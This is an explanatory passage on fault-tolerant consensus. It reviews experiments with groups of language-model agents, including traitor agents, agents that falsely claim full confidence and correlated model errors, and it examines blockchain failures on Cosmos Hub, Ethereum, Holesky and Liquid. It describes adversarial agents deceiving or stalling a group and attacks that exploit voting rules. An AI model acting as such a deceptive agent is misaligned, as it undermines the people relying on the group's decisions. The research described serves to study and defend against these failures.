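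*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) therefore tests a medical panel's consensus by presenting opposing evidence. Wrong answers changed in 14% to 26.5% of cases, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for correct ones. This difference helps the system decide when to abstain, but at least 73% of the wrong answers did not change.

Later papers classify a model's mistakes differently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats them as crash faults and concludes that 2f + 1 agents are enough. But a mistaken agent, unlike a crashed one, casts a wrong vote. 2f + 1 agents can still be enough when one program counts the votes and all working agents give the same answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses "Byzantine" for both deliberate attackers and agents that follow the protocol but answer unreliably.

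*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees don't apply, because language models behave randomly and the number of compromised agents can change. Randomness alone doesn't rule them out, since participants in Ben-Or's protocol flip coins. A changing number of compromised agents doesn't either, as long as it never exceeds f. But a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent can push that number past any limit the designer chose.

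A group that can't agree could hand the decision to a person, an option deVadoss and Artzt leave for future work. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) develops a method for groups of language models that uses past results to decide when to do this. The method doesn't guarantee safety for any individual decision or subgroup of decisions, so a system that is reliable across all payments could still be unreliable for payments to new suppliers.

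## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

In a classical consensus protocol, every honest participant runs a specified program exactly, but a language model that has only been asked to reach agreement has no such program to follow. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Frédéric Berdoz, Leonardo Rugli and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich tested how well groups of models reach agreement without one.

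### Agreeing on a number

In their game, each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposes a number with a short public explanation, sees what the others proposed, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when about two-thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No number is worth more than another, so honest agents have no reason to insist on their own.

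Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games without traitors, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Fewer than half succeeded, and in most failures the group ran out of time.

| Games without traitors | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All 600 | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, if the prompt warns of possible traitors | 59.1% |
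| Qwen3-14B, if the prompt rules traitors out | 75.4% |

A simple program would win all of these games in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. All the agents see the same list, so they all pick the same number, which one of them started with. The models failed at this easy problem, and merely warning them about traitors made them do worse.

The researchers then added one to four traitors to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one traitor sharply reduced the success rate. The groups usually timed out and rarely stopped with a wrong or divided result.

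This is partly due to the stopping rule. Traitors are told that voting to continue is "usually best", and if they all follow that advice, every vote needed to stop must come from an honest agent.

| Traitors | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents who can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four traitors, one doubtful honest agent can keep the game going by not voting to stop. The same rule makes wrong results rare, because all eight honest agents would have to vote to stop while they still disagreed or held a traitor's number. The game therefore favours safety over liveness, much as a large quorum does. But the rule can't fully explain the poor results, since groups with a single traitor also did badly, even though their games could end without the votes of two honest agents.

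The prompt may also have contributed. In one line, the honest agents' condition for winning is that "ALL agents must propose the SAME value", although in other lines only the honest agents' values count. An agent that took "ALL" literally would never vote to stop while a traitor proposed a different number.

The traitors were also weaker than Byzantine participants. They all worked from the same instructions, and they couldn't equivocate, impersonate anyone or suppress messages. The proof that n must exceed 3f relies on equivocation, so the game doesn't test that bound. Because every agent saw the same list, the honest ones could still have agreed in one round by taking the middle number. But no rule could guarantee that the chosen number was one an honest agent had started with, because a traitor's number looks like any other.

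### Moving the protocol into code

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used a similar game that runs for a fixed number of rounds instead of letting the agents vote to stop. The group succeeds if all the honest agents hold the same number at the end. The 15 honest agents ran Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Some traitors pushed for high numbers and others for low ones, to split the honest agents.

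Fifteen honest agents can tolerate up to seven traitors under the classical bound. The prompted agents often failed with far fewer. With the randomness of the models' output set to medium, they succeeded in 70% of games without traitors, 10% with two and 30% with four. Each figure comes from only ten games, which is probably why four traitors seem less harmful than two. In another set of games, groups with six traitors never succeeded, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

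Anand and Pappas then added a filter. Before an honest agent chooses its next number, ordinary code deletes the highest and lowest proposals, removing as many from each end as there are traitors. With the filter, every group with two or four traitors agreed at the same medium setting. The code doesn't need the exact number of traitors. When it always deleted six proposals from each end, groups with zero, two and four traitors still agreed every time.

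The filter suited these traitors, which were instructed to propose extreme numbers and had no information about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer traitor could evade it by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals.

Both games used models far below the current frontier, so their success rates are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. A better model might well find the lowest-number rule by itself. But the lesson for the payment agent doesn't depend on the success rates. Judging a payment takes a model or a person, but code can check whether five of the seven advisors have approved it and enforce the deadline, so there is no reason to leave the count to a model.

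### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Lifan Zheng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. With six of seven agents malicious and all seven able to talk to each other, their groups correctly answered nine of ten school mathematics questions and eight of ten questions about whether a request was safe to answer. They concluded that groups of language-model agents often tolerate a larger share of faulty members than the classical limit of one-third.

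However, the six "malicious" agents were copies of an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with the same ordinary prompt as the honest agent, GPT-4o-mini, so they weren't trying to deceive anyone. Each task used ten questions chosen because GPT-4o-mini usually got them right and GPT-3.5-turbo often got them wrong. Before the agents exchanged any messages, 62.9% of all seven agents' answers to the mathematics questions were already correct. Even if the honest agent was right every time, the other six must have been right about 57% of the time.

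The task also differs from consensus, because an agent can calculate the answer to a school mathematics question even if everyone else lies, while a lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from messages. The payment agent has both kinds of question. An advisor can calculate whether the items on an invoice add up to the total, but not whether the finance director approved a purchase.

Agreement is trivial when six of seven agents are malicious, because the one honest agent has no other honest agent to disagree with. The study measured whether answers were correct, which the theorem doesn't cover.

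Even a real consensus experiment could succeed with more than a third of its participants faulty without contradicting the theorem. The theorem means only that, for any protocol, some strategy by a third or more of the participants can defeat it, so other strategies may fail. Anand and Pappas give this explanation for why their own filter kept working with more than seven traitors.

### When agents lie about their confidence

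Zheng and colleagues also designed a method in which an agent adopts the answer of a more confident agent, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, each agent states its confidence, while another version estimates it from the model's internal activity. Either way, the group has to trust the confidence score that comes with each answer.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues tested this method against agents that give poor answers and claim to be completely confident. They compared it with their own method, in which each agent scores the others' answers for itself, discards up to three that score worse than its own, and then revises its answer. Each group had seven agents. The table shows how often the strong honest agents were right before and after talking.

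| Problems | Strong model | Liars | With claimed confidence | With the agents' own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the MATH test set | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| AIME 2025 competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 competition | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

A single liar was enough to break the confidence-based method. The new method did much better, but it still left the strong agents slightly less accurate than before they talked. In the last test, the four honest agents solved every problem by themselves, so a majority vote among all seven agents' first answers would have been right every time, by at least four votes to three. After the honest agents talked with the three liars, their accuracy fell to 93%.

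This supports collecting the payment advisors' votes before they see each other's, but discussion helped in some of the tests with weaker models. With the new method, strong agents improved from 68% to 72% on MATH-500, a larger set of mathematics problems, and weak agents improved from 42% to 55%. A group could still record everyone's independent vote first and use discussion only to help a person investigate a disagreement.

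*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) also exceeds the one-third limit on faulty members, but under stronger assumptions. Its agents sign messages, network delay has a known maximum, and a broadcast protocol prevents equivocation. A group can then tolerate any faulty minority.

In one system, some agents write answers and others score them. The system combines each answer's scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores can't move this point far. In one example, the system chose a correct answer with eight honest evaluators and six dishonest ones. With a seventh dishonest evaluator, it chose the dishonest answer, although the honest evaluators were still in the majority.

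The system correctly answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. Jo and Park estimated that a two-thirds vote on a leader's answer would get 64 right and a majority vote 50. They didn't run those votes, but assumed that the leader would propose a middling answer and that agents with worse answers would vote for it.

### Programs and models that fail together

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the number of faulty agents, but the designer of a real group has to estimate it. That estimate depends on whether the agents tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

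Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the results is supposed to outweigh any one team's mistakes. Some systems stop when the versions disagree. Swedish railways, for example, ran two versions of a signal-control program and turned the signals red if the results differed.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, instructed not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

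Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If failures had been independent, the chance of seeing even one such input in a million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000, even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, which is more than any of them did. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, even when they work alone. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

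Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

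In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

The effective number of votes is a way to express how much such a group loses. If n advisors' errors have an average correlation r, their votes carry about as much information as

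$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent votes. Three studies from 2026 calculated this number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates.

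| Group | Source | Correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges built from five small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 30 estimates by different small models | *Shared Item-Level Error* | 0.59 | 1.65 |

With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. This effective number indicates how little the extra votes add, but as Hossain and colleagues point out, it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

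In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same average accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong, and Kohli estimated that they would be right on 99.99% of the items they agreed on. The models were right on 90.9% of theirs. Some items were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may just be a minority view, but item difficulty explained less than a tenth of the accuracy gap between the panel and an independent one.

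Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier models from different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Consulting models from several companies therefore gives much less protection than it seems to.

### What shared errors do to a five-of-seven rule

If each of the seven advisors wrongly approves 10% of bad payments, independently of the others, a bad payment gets five approvals only 0.018% of the time. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula for calculating this probability when errors are correlated. Each advisor i has a hidden score

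$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where W is the same for all the advisors and $\varepsilon_i$ is different for each. Both are random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The advisor approves if its score is below a cutoff, which in this case is set so that each advisor approves 10% of bad payments. W might represent how convincing a forged invoice looks to every model, and $\varepsilon_i$ how one particular model happens to read it. If ρ is 0, the advisors err independently, and if ρ is close to 1, they nearly always vote alike.

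Li and Hai estimated ρ from 174,384 votes by 28 models on whether to approve facts, mathematical solutions, code and answers to common questions. For open models from different families, it averaged about 0.60 on bad cases. Using this value in the formula gives:

| Approvals required | Bad payments approved if errors are independent | Bad payments approved if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 10% |
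| 4 | 0.27% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 0.00064% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 0.65% |

The five-of-seven rule now lets through almost 200 times as many bad payments. Even requiring all seven advisors to approve lets through more bad payments than requiring four of seven independent advisors. ρ = 0.6 isn't an extreme assumption, because it is the correlation between the hidden scores. The correlation between the votes is lower, about 0.32 in this example, and Kohli's models and the three frontier models had higher correlations than that.

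If two of the seven advisors are hostile and approve everything, the share of bad payments that get through rises from 0.86% with independent errors to 6.5% with correlated errors (ρ = 0.6).

Shared errors also affect liveness. Suppose each advisor wrongly rejects 10% of good payments. The five-of-seven rule blocks 2.6% of good payments when errors are independent, but 10% when ρ = 0.6. With the same correlation, a unanimous rule blocks fewer good payments, 31% instead of 52%, because the advisors' mistaken rejections fall on fewer payments.

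Adding advisors of the same kind barely helps. A majority vote by seven advisors wrongly approves 6.1% of bad payments. With an unlimited number, the figure would still be

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.1)}{\sqrt{0.6}}\right) \approx 4.9\%,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Half of a single advisor's errors would remain.

Seven copies of one model are worse still. When Li and Hai sampled the same model repeatedly, the median ρ was 1.00, so the copies were little better than one advisor. This result also changes the calculation for retries, which was based on an advisor's votes on the same payment being independent. Retries are less dangerous if a model gives nearly the same answer every time, provided that the agent doesn't reword the request. But a good payment that the models wrongly reject will also probably fail again.

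Knowing the correlation helps a designer choose k. Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from half of their cases and used them to choose a threshold for the other half, given the relative losses from wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Allowing for correlation changed the best threshold in 41% of cases, but the gain was modest. Compared with a simple majority vote, choosing the threshold based on these losses reduced the average loss by about 13%, and allowing for correlation as well brought the total reduction to about 16%.

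They also found that unanimous approval can be a warning sign if the advisors' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. Seven approvals out of seven may then be weaker evidence that a payment is legitimate than five, because a forgery that fools one advisor tends to fool them all. A rule that only sets a minimum number of approvals can't account for this.

Choosing less similar advisors is more promising than raising k. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models make more mistakes, and the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

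People may be less alike than models. On the same items, Kohli calculated 5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2 for the models. But a human advisor's independence is of little use if they approve nearly everything, and the paid testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A designer can check for both problems by sending all seven advisors a set of old payments, including known frauds, and recording who approves which. If five of them approve the same fraud, it would have passed the five-of-seven rule, and the seemingly cautious assumption of at most two faulty advisors (f = 2) was wrong.

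## What deployed networks did when approvals failed

On several blockchains, more members have failed or stopped than the design allows for. Members called validators vote on each new block of transactions. On Cosmos Hub and Ethereum, validators deposit money as stake and their votes count in proportion to it, so the limit f is a share of the total stake instead of a number of machines. A block becomes final only when validators with about two-thirds of the stake have voted for it, so validators with a third of the stake can stop blocks from becoming final by not voting. Liquid, a smaller network, has a fixed list of 15 signers with one vote each.

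### A deliberate halt on Cosmos Hub

Late on November 30, 2026, the validators of Cosmos Hub stopped their blockchain at block 34,125,530 so that developers had time to distribute a patch for a critical vulnerability. According to CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026), the team announced that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users' money was safe, but it didn't disclose what the flaw was.

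Stopping the Cosmos Hub chain only required validators with a third of the voting power to shut down. Under its consensus protocol, which descends from Tendermint, the remaining validators then can't add another block or record conflicting payments, so the halt gives up liveness but preserves safety.

Cosmos Labs, the company that coordinated the halt, asked every validator to stop, although validators with a third of the voting power would have been enough to halt the chain. Figment, a company that runs validators, described the plan in a notice reposted as Pingoru's *Figment* (2026). Cosmos Labs would publish the patched software only after validators with at least 67% of the voting power had stopped, and the chain would restart eight hours later. The company probably wanted such a wide margin before publishing because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. One large validator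 returning with the old software could have restarted the vulnerable chain if only 34% of the voting power had stopped, but with 67% stopped, it would have taken validators with more than a third of all voting power.

CoinLab reported that the chain could resume only when validators with 67% of the voting power had installed the patch. This second 67% condition follows from the voting rule. The patch was ready by the next morning, and the team scheduled the restart for 11:00 UTC on December 1, about 12 hours after the halt. If Cosmos Labs kept to its eight hours' notice, the validators took about four hours to reach the first 67%. While the chain was down, nobody could transfer its currency, ATOM, and the exchange Gemini suspended ATOM deposits and withdrawals.

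It takes a third of the votes to stop the chain and two-thirds to restart it. A cautious minority can therefore stop the chain as a precaution without first persuading everyone else. A hostile minority of the same size could also stop it, and wouldn't announce when the chain would restart.

An attack in August that year shows why the developers might prefer a halt. Attackers exploited a flaw in Cosmos EVM, a software component that many blockchains share, on six chains. The Hacker News' *Cosmos EVM Flaw Exploited After Cosmos Labs Knew Every Blockchain Running It* (2026) reported that Cosmos Labs had already confirmed that all chains with the component were vulnerable. The August attack doesn't prove that anyone would have found the November flaw within 12 hours, and nobody has publicly linked the two.

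In September, the validators had halted Cosmos Hub only after an attack. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens of Neutron, a connected blockchain that was already winding down. The buyer then had enough votes to take control of two applications that held $9.5 million. The vote met its threshold and every ballot was valid, but a threshold offers little protection when someone can buy enough approvals for so little money.

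Toon (2026) reports in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* that the attacker got away with about a fifth of the money before the halts trapped the rest. Cosmos Hub was down for more than 24 hours. During that time, White reports, the validators moved more than a million ATOM from the attacker's wallet to one that several validator companies control together. This limited the damage but also showed that enough validators acting together can set aside the rule that only a wallet's owner can spend from it.

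### Ethereum's inactivity leak

Cosmos Hub stays halted until enough validators return. Ethereum's designers wanted their network to recover even if more than a third of the validators never came back. *Inactivity leak* (Edgington, 2026) explains the method. Validators vote once per epoch, a period of 6.4 minutes. If they finalize nothing for more than four epochs, the chain keeps growing, but absent validators start to lose stake. Their share of the vote shrinks until the validators still voting hold two-thirds of the remaining stake and can finalize blocks again.

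Each validator has an inactivity score. During a leak, the score rises by 4 for every epoch in which the validator fails to cast a correct vote on time, and falls by 1 for every epoch in which it succeeds. A validator with score s and balance B then loses

$$\frac{sB}{4\times 2^{24}}$$

in each epoch. After t epochs offline, a validator's score is about 4t, so the penalty keeps growing. The remaining balance is roughly

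$$B(t) = B_0\,e^{-t^2/2^{25}}.$$

An absent validator loses only about 0.15% of its stake on the first day, but 39% within 18 days. If a share p of the original stake keeps voting, finality returns when the absent validators' balances have fallen to the fraction

$$\frac{B(t)}{B_0} = \frac{p}{2(1-p)}.$$

Applying the two formulas gives the following times:

| Stake still voting | What absent validators have left when finality returns | Approximate time |
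|---|---|---|
| 65% | 93% of their stake | 7 days |
| 60% | 75% | 14 days |
| 55% | 61% | 18 days |
| 50% or less | 52%, at which point Ethereum expels them | 21 days |

In Edgington's simulation, an offline validator that started with 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency) is expelled after 4,686 epochs, or almost three weeks. He treats this as a rough upper limit on how long finality can be lost, however many validators are offline.

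The scoring spares validators with an unreliable connection if they vote at least 80% of the time, because four successes cancel one failure and keep their scores near zero. Nobody earns rewards for voting during a leak, which makes it more expensive for an attacker to knock other validators offline. The penalties also continue for a while after finality returns. If they stopped immediately, the active validators would hold barely two-thirds of the stake, and the loss of a few more could stop finality again.

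However, the leak penalizes validators cut off by a network failure in the same way as validators that have gone for good. If an outage splits Ethereum into two equal halves, each half counts the other as absent and reduces the other's stake, even if every validator is honest. After about three weeks, each half holds two-thirds of the stake on its own copy of the chain, and the two halves finalize conflicting histories. An ebb-and-flow protocol, as Neu and colleagues defined it, would never allow this with no faulty validators. *Inactivity leak* calls a permanent split a reasonable outcome for a problem that nobody can fix in a few weeks, and *Inactivity Leak unveiled*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, says the leak favours liveness at the expense of safety.

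*Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2024) showed that dishonest validators can bring about the split sooner. Suppose that 30% of the stake is dishonest and the outage divides the honest validators evenly. If the dishonest validators vote on both sides, 65% of the stake votes on each side, so both can finalize after about one week instead of three. Ethereum punishes validators for contradictory votes, but honest validators can't see both votes until the network reconnects.

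Pavloff and colleagues also found cases in which dishonest validators end up with more than a third of the voting power. Honest validators who are offline lose stake, while dishonest ones who keep voting don't. Suppose that, out of 100 units of stake, dishonest validators hold 30, honest validators who are voting hold 25, and honest validators who are offline hold 45. By the time finality returns after 18 days, the offline validators' stake has shrunk to 27.5 units. The dishonest validators then hold 30 of the remaining 82.5 units, or 36%.

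The payment agent would run a similar risk if it dropped silent advisors to avoid a stall. Suppose three honest advisors stop answering, and the agent removes them and requires three approvals from the remaining four. The two faulty advisors would then need only one honest advisor to make a mistake for a bad payment to be approved, compared with three under the original five-of-seven rule. Replacing the silent advisors would be safer than shrinking the group, but as with a retry, the agent must first cancel the outstanding requests.

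The leak first ran on Ethereum's main network in May 2023. The exchange Deribit reported that finality stopped for three epochs on May 11, which was too short to start the leak. It started the next day, when validators finalized nothing for nine epochs, or nearly an hour. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* explains that Prysm, one of the programs validators use to vote, received valid votes that referred to old checkpoints. Prysm had to recalculate earlier states of the chain to process these votes, which overloaded it.

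The network recovered by itself, and the Prysm team estimated the penalties at 28 ETH in total, or less than 0.00015 ETH per validator. Finality returned because enough validators started voting again, not because of the leak. A validator that was offline for nine epochs lost only about three millionths of its stake, far too little to give the validators still voting a two-thirds share. The episode therefore isn't evidence of how well the leak would work if a large share of validators went offline permanently.

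### A majority that was wrong on Holesky

The inactivity leak assumes that the validators who keep voting on the chain are right. In February 2025, most validators on Holesky, a public network for testing Ethereum upgrades, backed an invalid chain.

An Ethereum validator needs two programs: an execution client, which checks transactions, and a consensus client, which handles the voting. On February 24, Holesky switched to an upgrade called Pectra. *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025) traced the failure to three execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, which had the wrong address for the contract that receives validators' deposits. Some used the main network's address, while others had no setting for Holesky and defaulted to an address of all zeros. All three accepted a block they should have rejected. According to the community group EthStaker, two other clients,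 Erigon and Reth, worked correctly.

Limiting each implementation to a third of the validators, as Wong and colleagues advise, wouldn't necessarily have been enough here, because three implementations failed on the same block. If each had run on 25% of the validators, 75% would still have been wrong. This was a common-cause fault, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where separate programs failed on the same input. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* describes the result as honest validators behaving like adversaries. More than a third of the participants were Byzantine, even though nobody had attacked the network.

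*The Pectra Holesky Incident* (Seri-Levi), a developer's account of the failure, reports that the teams found the cause within an hour and quickly released corrected software. But more than two-thirds of the stake had already voted for the invalid chain, and one of its checkpoints had become "justified", the last stage before finality. Consensus clients ignore any block that doesn't build on the latest justified checkpoint, so even validators with corrected software had trouble returning to the valid chain.

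This rule normally protects safety, much like the locks in the protocol by Dwork and colleagues. On Holesky, honest validators had committed to something invalid, and the rule against contradicting themselves made the mistake harder to correct.

Ethereum also slashes (takes stake from) and expels validators that cast contradictory votes. Validators therefore use slashing protection, software that stops them from signing such votes. Many validators that had voted for the invalid chain couldn't vote for the valid one without being slashed. On February 27, EthStaker told operators to keep the protection. About 25 hours later, it told them to remove it, because the developers had decided to let many validators be slashed together in the hope of finalizing one epoch of the valid chain.

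The attempt failed because it didn't bring the valid chain to the 66% it needed. Operators could agree to sacrifice their stake because it has no monetary value on a test network. On the main network, the same plan would have required them to give up real money to repair a mistake in someone else's software.

The valid chain had little support at first. Beiko said at a developers' meeting that only about 10% of the stake was on it (Galaxy, *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*). *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes* records four to eight blocks per epoch, out of a possible 32.

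The long wait for finality caused new failures. Clients normally use finality to decide which old data and abandoned branches they can delete. Without it, storage on machines running Lighthouse, one of the consensus clients, grew from about 20 GB to more than 1 TB, and many of the machines ran out of memory. Seri-Levi found that the inactivity penalties worsened the problem by adding about 70 MB of data every epoch. The penalties, which were meant to restore finality, therefore made it harder for validators to stay online. The Lighthouse team later reduced the 70 MB to 4 MB.

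People had to settle which chain was correct. Developers added a setting that let operators tell Lighthouse to ignore the invalid block and everything built on it, and another that let operators connect directly to machines they trusted. They then coordinated operators to follow the valid chain. Beiko and Havel report that the chain finalized an epoch at 19:21 UTC on March 10, two weeks after the upgrade. One earlier estimate was that finality would return no sooner than March 28.

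By then, so many validators were due to leave that the exit queue was full for about a year and a half. Developers could no longer test how validators join and leave, so they opened a new test network, Hoodi. Sepolia, another test network, also had a configuration error in the same upgrade but recovered much faster. Nixo (2025), in *Checkpoint*, attributes the faster recovery partly to Sepolia's restricted list of validators, which made a repair easier to coordinate. Sepolia's error was also less severe and hadn't split off a majority of validators, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restricted list helped.

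### Eleven valid signatures on Liquid

On Liquid, a network connected to Bitcoin, users exchange bitcoin for tokens called L-BTC. A federation of 15 signers holds the bitcoin, and 11 of them must sign to pay any of it out. On September 6, 2026, the federation paid about 4,000 bitcoin, worth $318.7 million, in exchange for tokens that an attacker had created from nothing. The attacker hadn't stolen any of the signers' keys.

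With a threshold of 11 out of 15 signers, a thief with ten keys couldn't take the money, and the federation could still pay if four signers were offline. Any two groups of 11 share at least seven signers, so two conflicting payments could both go through only if at least seven signers approved both. Even if four signers were dishonest, a payment needed approval from at least seven honest ones. But these protections all depended on honest signers being able to recognize an invalid request.

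Liquid hides the amounts in its transactions, so the software checks them indirectly. One calculation confirms that total inputs equal total outputs. A separate "range proof" confirms that no hidden amount is negative. Without the second check, someone could put in 1 token and create outputs of 4,001 and −4,000. The totals would match, and the attacker could keep the 4,001 tokens and abandon the negative output.

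Checking a range proof takes a lot of computation, so the software stores a fingerprint of each check that succeeds. CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis* found that the fingerprint combined the proof with three other fields but didn't record where each field ended. Wong and colleagues had described the same kind of error in an application that joined names and amounts without separators. The attacker prepared a valid output and an invalid one whose joined fields formed the same 4,301-byte string. When the invalid output arrived, the software found the stored result for the valid one and skipped the check.

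An attempt to make the software safer had introduced this flaw. An earlier version's fingerprint covered only two of the four fields, and a developer added the other two so that a stored result would apply only to the exact case the software had checked.

| Time on September 6 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:52 | The attacker submits a setup transaction |
| 13:53 | A second transaction creates the unbacked tokens |
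| 14:01 | The attacker requests a withdrawal of about 2.65 bitcoin |
| 14:06 | The attacker requests another 3,996 bitcoin |
| 14:28 | The 3,996 bitcoin move to the attacker's own address |

The theft took less than 37 minutes. Before paying, each signer was supposed to check that the user had given up the same number of tokens and that the money was going to an approved address. Both checks passed because the attacker had given up the unbacked tokens and the approved address belonged to SideSwap, a service that handles withdrawals for other users. SideSwap set no limit on the amount and passed on nearly all of Liquid's bitcoin. It later acknowledged that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals.

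Some machines on the network rejected the unbacked tokens. They ran older versions of the software, and the chain split at the block that contained the fraudulent transaction. CertiK's analysis supports this account. The attacker's two outputs have different fingerprints under the older method, so a machine using that method would have run the full check and found the invalid proof.

At least 11 signers must have signed the payment, so at most four can have rejected it. Under the 11-of-15 rule, four rejections don't stop a payment, even if they are correct, so a signer that detected the fraud would have had no more effect than one that was offline. If the federation had paused withdrawals whenever machines disagreed about whether a block was valid, the older versions could have prevented the loss. But that rule would also cause more stalls, since one faulty machine could trigger a pause.

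More signers with the same software would not have helped. Fifteen signatures normally represent 15 separate decisions, but these all depended on whether one piece of code had a flaw. This is the extreme case of the correlated errors that researchers have found among language models. A check that works differently could have added more protection than another hundred signers. For example, a simple withdrawal limit can block a request for nearly all the funds without detecting that the range proof is false.

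The attacker claimed to be a benevolent hacker and returned 3,400 bitcoin the next day, but kept about 598.5, or 15%, as a reward. The negotiations turned into a dispute over security. In messages on the Bitcoin blockchain, the attacker accused Liquid's operators of spending far too little on it and demanded that they pay a 10% reward out of their own money. Liquid allowed some transactions again on September 18, but users still couldn't withdraw bitcoin because the federation held only 3,400 to back roughly 4,000 tokens.

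### What failed and who repaired it

| Case | What failed | What someone gave up on purpose | How the network recovered or was due to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Hub, November 2026 | Nothing, as far as the team knew | Liveness, before an attack | Cosmos Labs supplied a patch for validators to install |
| Ethereum, May 2023 | Finality, a form of liveness | Voting rewards and a tiny amount of stake | Enough validators resumed voting |
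| Holesky, February 2025 | Validity, then finality for two weeks | Slashing protection, without success | Developers coordinated operators to follow the valid chain |
| Liquid, September 2026 | Safety: the federation paid for unbacked tokens | Liveness, after the theft | Operators restored some transactions, but not withdrawals at first |

Cosmos Hub and Liquid both gave up liveness to protect money, but Liquid stopped too late. A halt protects only what is still inside the network, and by then the bitcoin was on another blockchain, where the federation could not freeze it. The September attacker on Neutron likewise kept the $1.8 million that had already reached Ethereum.

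On Cosmos Hub, missing votes stopped the chain as intended. On Holesky and Liquid, the votes arrived on time but were wrong, so waiting for more votes from the same software would only have confirmed the mistake. The inactivity leak can't repair such an error because it removes validators that disagree with the chain as well as those that are offline. If the invalid Holesky chain had kept its majority, the correct minority would have lost stake on it.

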